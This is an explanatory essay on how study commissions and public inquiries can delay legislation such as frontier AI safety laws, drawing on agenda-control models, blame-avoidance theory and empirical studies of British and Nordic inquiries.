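# Study Commissions and the Delay of AI Regulation

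## What a study commission is

A study commission is a temporary body that a government or legislature creates to examine a question and report on it. It has no power to make law. It may also be called a task force, working group, advisory panel or interim study committee. American politicians have long used such bodies for issues they find hard to settle, such as pensions and intelligence failures, and in the last few years they have used them for artificial intelligence.

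People disagree sharply about how useful commissions are. Mike Causey of the Washington Post joked in 1987 that the two ways to bury something in Washington are to dig a hole for it or to appoint "an advisory commission to report on whatchamaycallit." The political scientist Jordan Tama quotes the joke in *Terrorism and National Security Reform* but calls commissions "one of the best antidotes to polarization". Defenders often cite the panel that Alan Greenspan chaired in 1983, which won praise for breaking a deadlock over Social Security, the federal pension system.

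### Kinds of commission

Commissions differ in who creates them, who chooses the members and who gets the report.

| Kind | Who creates it | Who chooses the members | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional commission | Congress, usually by statute | Mostly congressional leaders, sometimes with the President | Congress, and in most cases the President too |
| Presidential commission | The President, by executive order or similar directive | The President | The President |
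| Governor's working group | A state governor | The governor | The governor |
| Legislative interim study committee | Leaders of a state legislature, for the months between sessions | The same leaders | The legislature or its leadership council |
| British public inquiry | A government minister | The minister, who picks the chair | The minister |

The Congressional Research Service, the nonpartisan research staff of Congress, keeps the best records on congressional commissions. Its *Congressional Commissions* (2026) defines a congressional commission as a temporary body that Congress establishes to advise or commemorate, that reports to Congress, and that has at least some members appointed by members of Congress. Congress has created more than 170 since 1989. A body's name doesn't reliably show whether it is a congressional commission, since permanent regulators also use the word "commission"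 and some congressional commissions are called boards or task forces.

Presidential commissions are better known but much rarer. Most panels that advise the executive branch come under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972. Stuessy and Marchsteiner (2024) count 1,021 such panels in fiscal year 2023 in *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*. Presidential directives accounted for 3 percent of them and statutes for 58 percent.

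A governor can create a working group with little more than a request. The group needs no vote to start work, and the legislature has no obligation to act on its findings. California Governor Gavin Newsom convened one on the most capable AI models in September 2024, after vetoing a safety bill, SB 1047 (Inside Global Tech, *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation*, 2025).

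Interim study committees are more closely tied to the legislature. In Wisconsin, a Joint Legislative Council of 22 legislators picks the topics, often those "difficult to resolve in the regular course of legislative business", according to the Wisconsin Legislative Council's *Public Member Service on Study Committees*. Legislators chair the committees, and members of the public vote alongside them.

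British public inquiries mostly examine past events to establish what happened, who was to blame and how to prevent a repeat. Those under the Inquiries Act 2005 can compel testimony, which few American study commissions can do. *Public inquiries*, a guide from the Institute for Government, a London think tank, notes that not all inquiries have to make recommendations and counts 22 under way or announced.

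Tama instead sorts commissions by origin. A crisis commission follows a disaster or scandal, while an agenda commission is formed without such an event because someone wants to advance a policy goal.

### From creation to a rule in force

Going from a decision to study a question to a binding rule takes seven steps: creation of the commission, appointment of its members, study, report, official response, bill and effective date. Each can take months.

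A study commission can be set up fastest when one person can order it. On 28 January 2004 David Kay, who had led the search for weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, told Congress that he had found none. By 6 February, according to Tama, President George W. Bush had signed the order for a commission on intelligence about such weapons. A congressional commission normally needs a statute, so its sponsors have to pass a bill before they can get advice on other legislation. Interim committees depend on the calendar. Wisconsin's Council chooses topics in the spring of even-numbered years, so a question that comes up that summer cannot be chosen for nearly two years.

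Commissions lose unplanned time while their members are being appointed. Federal statutes have allowed from 15 days to 18 months for naming members, and the Congressional Research Service's *Designing Congressional Commissions* (2022) warns that finding members, staff and offices may take six months or more. Giving more leaders a say in appointments wins more of them over, but it also increases the number of people who can be late. Funding also causes delays. The Afghanistan War Commission spent over a year arranging access to funds that Congress had already appropriated, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Funding a Congressional Advisory Commission* (2026). The commission postponed its first official meeting so that the time allowed for its work would not start running before the money arrived.

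Setting up a British inquiry can take years. The health secretary announced an inquiry into the Tees, Esk and Wear Valleys health trust in December 2025, but in September 2026 it still had no chair, and an inquiry cannot begin its substantive work without one. The inquiry into undercover policing held its opening session five years after it was announced. Setting up the Litvinenko inquiry, into the poisoning of a Russian exile, took a third of the inquiry's total duration.

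Congress has given some commissions less than six months for study and others three years or more. If the statute sets a calendar date for the report, late appointments shorten the time for study. If the deadline runs from the first meeting, the commission keeps its full working time, and any delay in setting up postpones the report. The Veterans' Disability Benefits Commission, which Congress created in 2003, had 60 days for appointments, 30 more to hold a first meeting and 15 months after that to report, or about a year and a half even without delays. British inquiries have no set time frame. Completed ones that began since 1990 have averaged just over three years, ranging from 45 days to more than 13 years. A criminal investigation into the same events or the loss of a chair can prolong them.

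Once the study is finished, the commission must agree on a text. Where the two parties hold equal numbers of seats, neither may be able to win a majority for anything. British inquiries must send warning letters to people the report may criticise, then wait for and consider their replies. Some of the time spent at this stage is useful. The California group, for example, published a draft in March 2025, took public comments and issued its final report on 17 June, according to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws* (2025).

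The law requires very little after a commission publishes its report, so a proposal can lapse without anyone having to vote against it. Under the U.S. Code, the President has one year after a presidential committee's public report to send Congress either proposals for action or reasons for inaction. Stuessy and Marchsteiner find no similar duty for advisory committees created in other ways, and Congress may ignore its own commissions. Britain has the same gap. A House of Lords committee concluded in 2024 that inquiries too often fail "chiefly because when they report there is no obligation on government to act", as quoted in Local Government Lawyer's *Peers criticise failure to follow up on public inquiry recommendations*.

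If a commission's proposal survives, someone still has to get a bill passed. Wisconsin's committees shorten that job by reporting their recommendations as bill drafts, according to a Wisconsin Legislative Council brochure. The drafts then need votes from 12 of the Joint Legislative Council's 22 members, according to the Wisconsin Legislative Council's *About the Joint Legislative Council*, and cannot be introduced until the next legislative session. A topic chosen in spring 2026 therefore cannot become a bill by this route before 2027. Congress has occasionally fast-tracked a commission's proposals to a vote, as it did with military base closures, but most reports get no such priority.

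The last step is for the law to take effect. According to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026), new California laws usually take effect the following January unless two-thirds of legislators vote for an urgency clause. Lawmakers can also choose a much later date. California has enacted a mandatory registry for people who audit AI systems, but it doesn't start until 2029.

### Added delay

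Adding up those steps gives the time a commission takes, which is a poor measure of the delay it causes. Added delay is the difference between two dates:

added delay = (date the rule takes effect with the commission) − (date it would have taken effect without the commission)

Suppose a legislature creates a commission in January 2025, receives its report that December, and passes a law in 2026 that takes effect in January 2027. That is two years after the commission began, but the same dates are consistent with different added delays, depending on when the law would have taken effect without the commission. If the votes for the same bill were already there in 2025 and the law could have been in force by January 2026, the added delay is one year. If the votes were not going to be there until 2026 anyway, the added delay is zero. If the bill would have kept failing until 2028 without an agreement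 that the commission supplied, the law took effect two years early, so the added delay is minus two years.

The delay is the time between when a rule would have arrived without the commission and when it did arrive, and it can't always be calculated. A commission may kill a bill that had the votes to pass, or it may produce a rule that would otherwise never have existed, and in either case one of the dates is missing. The two dates must also belong to the same rule. Commissions often change what a bill contains, so a weak law in 2027 shouldn't be counted as a strong law that arrived early.

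Nobody can observe when a law would have passed without the commission, so any figure for added delay is an estimate based on a count of votes before the commission began, the fate of similar bills elsewhere, or the testimony of people who took part. The estimate also depends on which events one assumes did not happen. If Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 without convening a working group, California would still have had no such law that autumn. The group added to the wait after the veto only if the prospect of convening it made the bill easier to veto, or if legislators then held back a new bill until the experts had reported.

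### Purpose and effect

Critics tend to conflate whether someone created a commission to postpone action with whether the commission did postpone it. James Bodner, a former Defense Department official, told Tama that most commissions come into being for reasons "other than producing results", and that most produce none. Those are separate claims, since a commission created for other reasons can still produce results.

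One example is the commission that Bush created in February 2004, chaired by Charles Robb, a former Democratic senator, and Laurence Silberman, a federal judge. Tama concludes that Bush acted mainly to defuse political pressure in an election year. Democratic leaders complained that the mandate left out the White House's handling of intelligence. When the report came out in March 2005, a New York Times editorial suggested that the commission could have saved paper by not publishing it. Yet the White House pressed agencies to act on its 74 proposals. Within about a year, the FBI had a national security branch under the budgetary authority of the new director of national intelligence, and the Justice Department had a national security division. The FBI's director had opposed the first change, and Justice officials had split over the second.

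The White House had not considered overhauls on that scale before the report, and a Justice Department official said of them, "They wouldn't have happened but for the commission." Officials' accounts of what would otherwise have happened are usually weak evidence, but this one carries more weight because a senior FBI official whose bureau had resisted the changes agreed. Their testimony covers only these reorganisations, however. The failure to find weapons in Iraq was already pushing the administration towards some reform of intelligence, and Tama gives that scandal a large share of the credit. The case fits Tama's broader finding that panels formed to deflect pressure tend to trigger more reform than panels formed to influence policy.

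Even when its sponsors are sincere, a study commission can delay a law because its members or funding arrive late, or because legislators who were ready to vote decide to wait for its report.

Commissions also often have mixed purposes. The Congressional Research Service lists "deferral" among the reasons Congress hands work to commissions, and under that heading it includes showing constituents a response, finding another forum for a hard problem, and gaining time to develop sound policy or gather support for it. Only some of these purposes are evasive. The dispute concerns a narrower kind of deferral, in which lawmakers use a commission to put off a decision they would otherwise have to make or openly refuse to make. Evidence of this lies in the commission's timing, its mandate and what its sponsors said to each other, but that evidence does not show how much delay the commission added.

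### Frontier AI safeguards

In AI policy, the rules at stake are mostly frontier AI safeguards, which are legal duties on the developers of the most capable models, such as testing for dangerous abilities, reporting serious incidents and submitting to outside audits. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws of this kind, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes as oversight through transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A safety framework is a developer's written account of how it manages its models' risks. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a consensus is forming around requiring developers to adopt and publish one.

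California's SB 53 requires developers to publish frameworks and report critical incidents, and protects whistleblowers. Illinois also requires independent third-party audits (Morrison Foerster, *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws*, 2026). Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law. The existing laws mostly require disclosure, and Moses points out that California sets no safety standard that a model must meet before release.

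The usual argument for studying first is that legislators know too little to write good rules. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, partly agrees, writing that rules that come too early may entrench ineffective policies, while rules that come too late may leave society exposed to serious risks. SB 53 is meant to ease that dilemma by requiring companies to disclose evidence about risk while the law is in force. Legislatures otherwise leave this part of the fact-finding to a commission.

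## How a commission lets legislators postpone a decision

Legislators who create a commission usually say they need facts before they can act. Critics reply that the facts are often already available and that few politicians want to use them. Steve Chapman made this argument in *The ruse of bipartisan commissions*, a Washington Examiner column about a presidential panel that had recommended more early voting and online voter registration. Chapman wrote that states cutting back early voting were doing so for partisan advantage and that no report would change their minds. Chapman argued that most panels either "delay action on issues lawmakers want to duck" or give critics of a settled policy a harmless outlet.

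The American diplomat George Kennan explained in *What Is to Be Done?* why a president or governor facing a demand for an awkward decision appoints a commission. Doing so "buys time", takes advantage of the short memories of press and public, and commits the official to very little. President Richard Nixon was especially fond of the tactic, according to Time magazine, which put the number of his commissions at nearly 50. In 1971 Nixon told a press conference that if a new commission on marijuana favoured legalisation, "I will not follow that recommendation."

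These accounts are better evidence that politicians ignore commissions than that commissions cause delay. Chapman's main examples are the Simpson-Bowles fiscal commission of 2010, most of whose proposals never passed, and the Iraq Study Group of 2006, which called for a phased withdrawal that President George W. Bush did not carry out. Chapman doesn't show that Congress or the President was about to act in either case and that a commission stopped them. Critics also need to explain why someone who wants a delay would appoint a commission instead of simply refusing to act. Political scientists have studied how officials keep a decision from coming to a vote and why they avoid refusing it openly, but most of that research isn't about commissions.

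### Keeping an issue from a vote

In the 1950s and early 1960s, many political scientists measured power by looking at who won disputes. Bachrach and Baratz (1962), in *Two Faces of Power*, objected that this method misses disputes that never reach a decision. They argued that people also exercise power by sustaining "values and rules of procedure" that keep an issue out of public debate. They later called this nondecision-making. It is hard to see because, at its most successful, it involves no identifiable decision on the issue.

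Richard Lee, the mayor of New Haven, took urban renewal plans to a citizens' commission that included prominent business people. The political scientist Robert Dahl concluded that the commission had little power, noting that it never vetoed Lee's proposals. Bachrach and Baratz thought it just as plausible that Lee proposed only what the commission would accept. Wolfinger (1971), in *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics*, answered that Dahl had much more evidence than the missing vetoes, and that by the early 1960s people in New Haven thought the mayor controlled the commission. The missing vetoes alone would have fit either account.

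Wolfinger complained more generally that nobody, including the scholars who introduced the idea, had done empirical research explicitly on nondecisions, because the data are so hard to get. By 1970 the definition had also grown to cover the House Rules Committee and even the liberal majorities on Baltimore's municipal task forces, so that a decision-maker seemed to commit a nondecision "every time he wins". Study commissions are easier to investigate than most nondecisions because they are created on a known date, often while a bill is pending, and their mandate and membership are usually public.

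Bachrach and Baratz say little about which officials can keep a bill from a vote. In *Setting the Agenda*, their 2005 study of the US House of Representatives, Cox and McCubbins attribute this power to the offices that the majority party controls. Agenda control is the power to decide which proposals come to a vote, and in what form. A gatekeeper is a person or body that can stop a proposal from being decided. A committee chair can refuse to schedule hearings, a committee can vote not to send a bill to the floor, and the speaker can hold a bill back. In each case, the full House does not vote on the bill itself. Members could overrule the gatekeeper through a series of floor votes, but Cox and McCubbins argue that this usually takes too much effort.

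Their theory also explains why leaders might want to avoid a vote on a bill that would pass. A bill can split the majority party and pass with the votes of the opposition and a minority of the party's own members. Party leaders hold their posts on the understanding that they won't push such bills. The more a party's members disagree, the more they value the power to stop one another's bills. Referring a divisive question to a commission would keep it off the floor without requiring the party to agree on an answer.

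In *Party Power or Preferences*, Cox, Kousser and McCubbins looked for the effects of agenda control in state legislatures where agenda powers had changed while the membership stayed much the same. They found effects, though not massive ones. Agenda control gives gatekeepers an advantage, but it does not let them decide every outcome.

### Why open refusal is costly

A legislator who controls whether a bill advances can quietly let it die, and needs a commission only when voters, journalists or other legislators are watching. Weaver (1986), in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, argued that politicians are driven mainly by the wish to avoid blame for unpopular actions, and only secondarily by the wish to claim credit for popular ones. He attributed this to voters' negativity bias, meaning that they react more strongly to losses than to gains. Politicians respond by limiting the agenda, finding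 scapegoats, shifting responsibility to others and joining whichever side is winning.

A commission lets politicians take a bill off the calendar and make a panel responsible for working out what to do about the problem. Suppose a legislature is considering a bill to regulate AI developers. Legislators who vote for it anger the companies that would have to comply, and those who vote against it can expect to be blamed after the next serious accident. Voting to study the matter instead lets them avoid both kinds of blame, at least until the report comes out.

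### A worked example

In a simple model, possible laws range in strictness from 0 to 10. The status quo, meaning the rules that stay in force if nothing new passes, is at 2. The median legislator, who is in the middle when all members are ranked by preferred strictness, wants 7. The gatekeeper, such as a committee chair, wants 3. Both dislike a law in proportion to its distance from the strictness they prefer.

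If the bill reaches the floor and members can amend it freely, it ends up at 7, because a majority prefers 7 to any alternative. The gatekeeper would then be 4 points from the preferred law. If the bill never reaches the floor, the status quo remains and the gatekeeper is only 1 point away. Blocking is therefore worth 3 points:

gain from blocking = |7 − 3| − |2 − 3| = 4 − 1 = 3

Blocking also brings blame, which can be measured in the same points, by how much strictness the gatekeeper would accept to avoid it. Call the blame for open blocking c and the blame for appointing a commission c′, and assume that c′ is smaller. Assume for now that the commission's report leads to nothing, so appointing it is another way to block the bill. The gatekeeper blocks the bill by whichever method brings less blame, if that blame is under 3.

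| Blame for open blocking (c) | Blame for a commission (c′) | Result if no commission is possible | Result if a commission is possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | Bill blocked, rules stay at 2 | Rules stay at 2, with less blame |
| 5 | 1 | Bill passes at 7 | Rules stay at 2 |
| 5 | 4 | Bill passes at 7 | Bill passes at 7 |

The commission changes the result only when c′, the political damage to the gatekeeper from appointing it, is below 3 and c, the damage from openly blocking the bill, is above 3. If c is 2, the gatekeeper would block the bill anyway, so the commission adds no delay, however cynical the reasons for appointing it. If even appointing a commission does damage of 4, the public is watching closely enough to see it as a dodge, and the gatekeeper does better to let the bill through. The critics' account therefore applies to bills whose open rejection would hurt the gatekeeper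 but whose referral to a panel would still seem respectable.

Nobody has measured c and c′, and some research suggests that evasion is not always the better choice for a politician. In experiments on how citizens judge executives in a crisis, Miller and Reeves (*Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here?*) found that leaders who accepted responsibility did better than those who tried to deflect blame, because people thought better of their leadership. The finding may not carry over to a legislator who appoints a commission, who can claim to be taking the problem seriously. Wenzelburger (2014), in *Blame avoidance, electoral punishment and the perceptions of risk*, reports no systematic punishment at elections for welfare state cuts, which scholars had long thought dangerous for governments. Politicians may therefore fear more blame than they would get. In the worked example only the fear matters,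 because the gatekeeper acts on expected blame.

### A weaker law instead of no law

So far the commission has only stopped the bill, but a gatekeeper who controls what it proposes can gain more than that. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) analyses the advantage of being the only person who can make a proposal, with local spending in mind. A school superintendent, for example, proposes a budget, and residents vote it up or down. If they reject it, spending reverts to a level fixed by law. The median voter cannot hold out for a better proposal, because no one else can make one. The superintendent can therefore ask for the largest budget that a majority still prefers to the level fixed by law.

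A proposer can extract more when the fallback is worse. Oregon let each school district levy a certain sum without a vote, based on a 1916 figure that grew by 6 percent a year. In many districts that figure was zero. Romer and Rosenthal predicted that, other things equal, districts with the lowest fallbacks would end up with the highest budgets, because their voters had the most to lose by voting no. They left testing this prediction to later work.

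In the gatekeeper example, the median legislator is 5 points from the status quo at 2 and prefers any law closer than that, which on this scale means any law above 2. The gatekeeper arranges for the commission to recommend 3 and puts it to a vote with no amendments allowed. The median legislator votes for 3 because it is better than 2. This gives the gatekeeper their ideal law, which they prefer to both the full bill at 7 and the status quo.

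The legislature had a majority for a law at 7 but passed one at 3. Judging the commission only by whether it led to a law would count this as a success. In California, SB 53 was narrower than the bill that Governor Newsom had vetoed, which raises the question of whether the commission weakened the law there too. Comparing the two texts is not enough to answer it, since a bill may shrink because its supporters changed their minds.

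The gatekeeper has less room when the status quo is stricter. If it is 5 instead of 2, the median legislator is only 2 points away from it and rejects anything below 5. A proposal at 3 then fails, and the gatekeeper can do no better than leave the rules at 5. Proposal power can also favour strict laws. If the status quo is 2 and someone who wants 10 controls the commission, the median legislator will accept 10, which is 3 points too strict, rather than keep rules that are 5 points too lax.

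All of this depends on a take-it-or-leave-it vote, which a study commission has no power to arrange. If members can amend the recommendation of 3, they will move it back up to 7. To prevent this, the gatekeeper must control the rules of debate, bring the bill up too late for amendments, or threaten to kill any version that departs from the report. Legislators won't believe the threat if the gatekeeper would lose more by blocking the bill than the 3 points that blocking saves. But a report from respected experts may reduce that loss, c, because the gatekeeper can claim to be defending the experts' recommendation against people who want to go further. If c drops below 3, the threat becomes believable and legislators may settle for the weaker law.

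### Rival bills and the calendar

A commission can also defeat a bill by giving wavering legislators something else to support. *A Theory of Commission Influence* (Tama 2011) lists pre-empting an unwanted initiative among the reasons scholars have found for creating commissions, along with winning political cover and defusing public pressure. The list does not show how often pre-emption is the motive.

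Suppose 55 members of a 100-member chamber prefer a bill to the status quo and 45 oppose it. If the bill comes up first, it passes. But suppose 10 of the 55 would rather study the question than vote for the bill, because the bill would make them enemies at home. If a motion to create a commission comes up first, the 45 opponents and these 10 supporters pass it 55 to 45, and the bill never gets a vote. Scheduling the commission vote first is therefore enough to stop the bill. The same 10 members can also decline to support any other bill on the subject until the commission reports.

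Deferral can also work by using up time. Delay alone is worth less to a gatekeeper than the earlier figure of 3 suggests, since that figure assumed the bill was permanently dead. Suppose the gatekeeper looks four years ahead and the commission holds up the law for one of them. The commission saves the gatekeeper 3 points in one year out of four, an average of 0.75 a year, and is worth appointing only if c′ is below 0.75. A short delay is usually worthwhile only if something might change in the meantime, which an election or the end of a session makes more likely.

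In many legislatures, bills that have not passed die when the term ends. To revive one, its supporters need new hearings, another place on the calendar and, if the original sponsor has left, a new sponsor. Cox and McCubbins treat floor time as a scarce resource that every bill needs, so even a popular bill can fail if it has to compete for that time twice. When a commission's report is due after the last day for passing bills, a bill that waits for the report has to start again, even if no one has opposed it.

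An election can change the median legislator too. If the bill passes now, it will be at 7, which is 4 points from what the gatekeeper wants. Suppose the election is equally likely to leave the median at 7 or move it to 3, and that legislators leave a law alone once they have passed it. Waiting then cuts the gatekeeper's expected distance from 4 points to 2. If the election is instead equally likely to leave the median at 7 or move it to 9, waiting raises the expected distance to 5, and the gatekeeper should let the bill pass now. A report date just after an election therefore suggests deferral only if the person who chose it expected the election to go well for opponents of the bill.

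The prospect of an election also changes what supporters will accept. Today's median legislator wants 7 but faces an even chance of a law at 7 or 3 after the election, an average loss of 2 points. Leaving aside the year of waiting, that legislator should accept anything from 5 upwards now. Opponents can therefore bargain for a weaker bill by threatening to create a commission, without ever creating one.

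### What the model leaves out

The numbers above are for a case with one gatekeeper, one issue and preferences that everyone knows. Romer and Rosenthal acknowledged similar limits in their own analysis, which considered a single vote and left out uncertainty, vote trading and coalition formation. They also warned that legislators can bargain and draft alternatives far more easily than voters in a referendum can. A supporter of the bill might offer the committee chair a vote on something unrelated in return for a hearing. There may also be several gatekeepers, since a bill usually has to pass two chambers and then escape a veto by a governor or president. An opponent who expects someone else to block the bill can even support it safely.

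Supporters can also override the gatekeeper if they have a majority. This would move the rules from 2 to 7, a gain of 5 points for the median legislator, and the block fails when that gain exceeds the trouble of overriding. A commission makes overriding less attractive even if nobody is fooled by it, because members who expect a report and a bill within a year would only get the law a year sooner by overriding. Over the same four-year horizon, the gain from overriding falls from 5 points to an average of 1.25. The commission has this effect only if members believe that a vote will follow the report.

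The assumption that the gatekeeper controls the commission is often doubtful. Leaders of both parties often share the appointments, and members with reputations to protect may not want to sign a report written to suit someone else. Some commissions have gone well beyond what their creators wanted. If a panel appointed to bury a bill endorses it at 7, the gatekeeper is worse off than before, because blocking the bill now means rejecting the advice of people the gatekeeper helped to choose. Nixon's advance announcement that he would reject advice to legalise marijuana makes sense as protection against this risk. It made the report easier to ignore later, but it also gave anyone who heard it reason to doubt that the study was sincere.

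A study can also change minds, including the gatekeeper's. The gatekeeper blocks the bill only if their preferred law is closer to the status quo at 2 than to the bill at 7, which means it is below 4.5. If the commission's evidence moves the gatekeeper from 3 to 5, the bill is 2 points away and the status quo is 3, so the gatekeeper will let the bill through even if blocking it would bring no blame. The evidence might also persuade the median legislator that 7 is unworkable and that 5 would do more good. The final law would then be weaker than the original bill, even though no one had manipulated the process. Because the model treats preferences as fixed, every delay counts as a loss to the majority, even if legislators learn something from it about the rule they are voting on.

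Blame also changes over time. *From Claiming Credit to Avoiding Blame*, a study of how Congress handled asbestos, describes legislators who move from claiming credit to avoiding blame as conditions change. Congress partly shapes those conditions, because it can make it easier or harder for the public to learn what is going on. A gatekeeper who would take 5 units of blame for blocking a bill in the month after a scandal might take only 2 a year later, and could then refuse it openly when the report arrives. If publishing the report brings the scandal back into the news, the blame could rise again.

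## Whether commissions take an issue out of public view

If blame for blocking a bill falls with time, a gatekeeper gains by waiting. Critics of commissions add that appointing one makes public attention fade faster. This is the long-grass claim, after the British phrase for kicking a ball where nobody will find it. If the claim is right, a commission both delays a bill and reduces the public pressure that might have passed it later.

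At least some politicians see commissions as a way to take an issue out of public view. Jack Straw, a former home secretary, wrote in his autobiography that he had "half a thought" of scrapping a freedom of information bill and wanted to "kick it into the long grass with a Royal Commission" (quoted in Street, Harker and Cross, *Public Inquiries and UK Press Regulation*). Flinders (2024), in *The New Politics of Public Inquiries*, writes that academic studies have generally asked whether inquiries are truly independent or merely help governments avoid blame.

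### A test on 40 British events

In *Scything the grass*, Sulitzeanu-Kenan (2007) ran what was, to the author's knowledge, the first test of the claim, using 40 British disasters, scandals and policy failures between 1984 and 2003. Ministers appointed a public inquiry into 18 of them, including the Hillsborough stadium disaster and the Dunblane school shooting. In the other 22, such as the collapse of Barings bank, a national newspaper reported a call for an inquiry but ministers did not appoint one in response. The sale of arms to Iraq appears in both groups because calls for an inquiry in July 1991 went unanswered, but ministers appointed one in November 1992.

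Sulitzeanu-Kenan counted only independent inquiries that sat in public, and left out inquiries into events that happened while another party was in government, since ministers have little blame to avoid in those cases.

Opinion polls rarely cover single events, so the study measured attention by counting articles in two national broadsheets. The count covered the eight weeks after each event, in two-week periods, and excluded passing mentions, such as football reports that referred to Hillsborough. An index that also weighted articles by length and page position tracked the simple count almost exactly.

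Comparing coverage before and after each appointment would have been the obvious method, but ministers often moved too fast for that. In eight of the 18 cases they appointed the inquiry within a day of the event. Sulitzeanu-Kenan therefore compared how quickly coverage faded with and without an inquiry:

coverage = b₀ + b₁ × time + b₂ × inquiry + b₃ × (inquiry × time)

"Inquiry" equals 1 if ministers appointed one and 0 if they did not. b₁ is the change in coverage from one period to the next without an inquiry, and b₂ allows the two groups to start at different levels. If the long-grass claim is right, b₃, the extra change per period when there is an inquiry, should be negative. The actual test was an analysis of variance, which allows coverage to fall by a different amount in each period.

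Coverage fell steeply in both groups (F = 45.230, p < .001), mostly in the first two to three weeks. It did not fall significantly faster after an inquiry (F = 1.503, p = .229). If inquiries had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large in about 23 of every 100 such studies. The difference was also not significant between any two successive periods (p = .192, .992 and .614).

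Sulitzeanu-Kenan also checked whether pressure on the government to appoint an inquiry affected how quickly coverage faded. In five cases, newspapers had reported calls for an inquiry before ministers appointed one, and coverage of those cases faded at about the same rate as coverage of the other 13. The timing of the event relative to general elections made no significant difference.

### Why the claim looks true

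Sulitzeanu-Kenan's early analyses seemed to confirm the claim that inquiries take issues out of public view. They compared events that had led to inquiries with a wider set that had not, and coverage fell faster in the inquiry group. But that difference appeared only between the first and second periods, which suggested that ministers tend to appoint inquiries into the events with the most coverage, where coverage has further to fall. Across the 40 events in the final sample, coverage in the first fortnight correlated at .923 with the drop from the first fortnight to the second. Part of that correlation arises because the drop is calculated from the first fortnight's coverage, but the same arithmetic distorts any comparison of the two groups that doesn't adjust for initial coverage.

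Suppose a rail crash gets 60 articles in the first fortnight and 10 in the second, while a prison escape gets 20 and then 8. Coverage of the crash falls by 50 articles and coverage of the escape by 12. If ministers appoint an inquiry into the crash alone, the inquiry seems to have cut coverage by 38 articles, even if coverage of the crash would have fallen just as much without it.

To correct for this, Sulitzeanu-Kenan chose as comparisons the events without inquiries that had the heaviest initial coverage each year. Events with inquiries still began with an average of 56.0 articles per newspaper per week, against 35.7 for the others, though the gap was not statistically significant (p = .122). This gap should have biased the test toward the long-grass claim, because coverage of the inquiry group had further to fall, but the test found no significant effect.

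Sulitzeanu-Kenan suggests that politicians, journalists and academics repeat the mistake in the early analyses. They see a scandal fill the newspapers, a minister announce an inquiry and the story disappear within weeks. They rarely compare it with an equally prominent scandal that had no inquiry, so they attribute to the inquiry a drop in coverage that would have happened anyway. The study did not test this idea, but it would explain why so many people believe that inquiries take issues out of public view.

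### How far the finding reaches

The study doesn't support the claim that inquiries take issues out of public view, but it doesn't disprove it either, because with only 18 inquiries and 22 comparisons it could easily have missed a modest effect. It also measured only the amount of coverage. An inquiry might change what newspapers write about, for instance from the minister's conduct to the judge's hearings, without changing how many articles they print.

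Eight weeks is also only about 5 percent of the three years that British inquiries take on average, so the data can't show whether an inquiry keeps an issue quiet in its second year or brings it back to the front pages when the report comes out.

The study's biggest limitation for legislation is that every inquiry in its sample looked into something that had already happened. Sulitzeanu-Kenan excluded advisory bodies, whose job is to propose future policy, and mentions Lord Donaldson's inquiry after the Braer oil tanker disaster as a forward-looking one. The press may cover the two kinds differently. Coverage of a disaster starts at once and fades as new facts run out, whether or not a judge is investigating. A bill makes news through hearings, amendments and votes, and a commission that takes the bill off the calendar removes those occasions for coverage. The claim that commissions take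 an issue out of public view could therefore be true for bills even if it is false for disasters. But a commission's own hearings and drafts may give reporters something to cover.

Later research on crises has not supported the claim either. *Fighting Fires in Testing Times* (Hood, Jennings and colleagues, 2007) tracked about 100 days of press criticism after each of two failures in school-leaving exams, in Scotland in 2000 and England in 2002. It estimated how each official response affected the next day's level of blame, and concluded that the findings cast doubt on the idea that inquiries take an issue out of public view. In England, the government set the terms of an inquiry on 20 September 2002 and received an interim report a week later, but the education secretary still resigned on 24 October. Two cases cannot settle the matter, but a later review, *Blame Avoidance and Crisis Inquiries*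 (2020), also reports no evidence that appointing an inquiry changes how much coverage a crisis receives.

British press regulation is a closer parallel to a legislature with a bill before it. Street and colleagues describe two governments that answered a backbencher's bill with a committee. One responded to a privacy bill by setting up the Younger Committee, which reported in 1972. The other set up the Calcutt Committee when a bill giving people a right of reply to newspapers reached its third reading in 1989. Both look like deferral, but backbenchers kept raising the subject after Younger reported. Between the royal commission of 1974 and Calcutt's first report in 1990, they introduced eight more bills on the press, seven of them about privacy or the right of reply.

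After Calcutt called for statutory regulation in 1993, however, the government took two years to decide not to act, and almost 20 years of inactivity followed. Street and colleagues think the power of newspapers to resist change matters as much as any weakness in the inquiry system. Their account has no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the bills would have attracted more attention, or done better, without the committees.

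### When governments appoint commissions

The evidence about motives is stronger. *Reflection in the Shadow of Blame* (2010) is a statistical study of when British ministers appoint inquiries after a crisis. Ministers appointed inquiries in about 6.6 percent of the cases in the population it covers, which included 620 issues without an inquiry. Coders rated how close the blame lay to the government, treating blame on private companies or local councils as "remote". Short-term blame avoidance, the amount of media coverage and the government's popularity all strongly influenced whether ministers appointed an inquiry.

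These results fit Weaver's argument that politicians put avoiding blame ahead of claiming credit. They also support Sulitzeanu-Kenan's explanation of why the long-grass claim looks true. If heavy coverage helps cause the appointment of an inquiry, an unmatched comparison will show coverage falling further for events with inquiries than for those without. But the study is about reactions to crises, and a minister who wants to escape blame for a train crash may not be trying to stop a law on rail safety.

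*The politics of policy inquiry commissions* (Hesstvedt and Christiansen, 2021) covers more than 2,000 commission appointments in Denmark and Norway between 1971 and 2017. These commissions are more like American study commissions because they help to prepare policy. Minority governments, coalitions and left-leaning governments appointed more commissions than other governments, although the results differed slightly between the two countries. Hesstvedt and Christiansen found only partial support for their expectation that governments appoint more commissions on issues prominent in the parties' agendas.

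Governments do not appoint more commissions simply because they are busier. The number of laws passed in a parliamentary year had almost no correlation with the number of commissions appointed in Denmark (−.05) and only a low to moderate one in Norway (.25).

Minority and coalition governments could appoint commissions to find agreement or to avoid a vote. A minority government cannot pass a bill alone, so it may use a commission to find out what other parties will accept, or to put off a vote it expects to lose. Coalition partners who disagree have the same reason as a split majority party to keep a divisive bill off the floor. The appointment figures fit both explanations.

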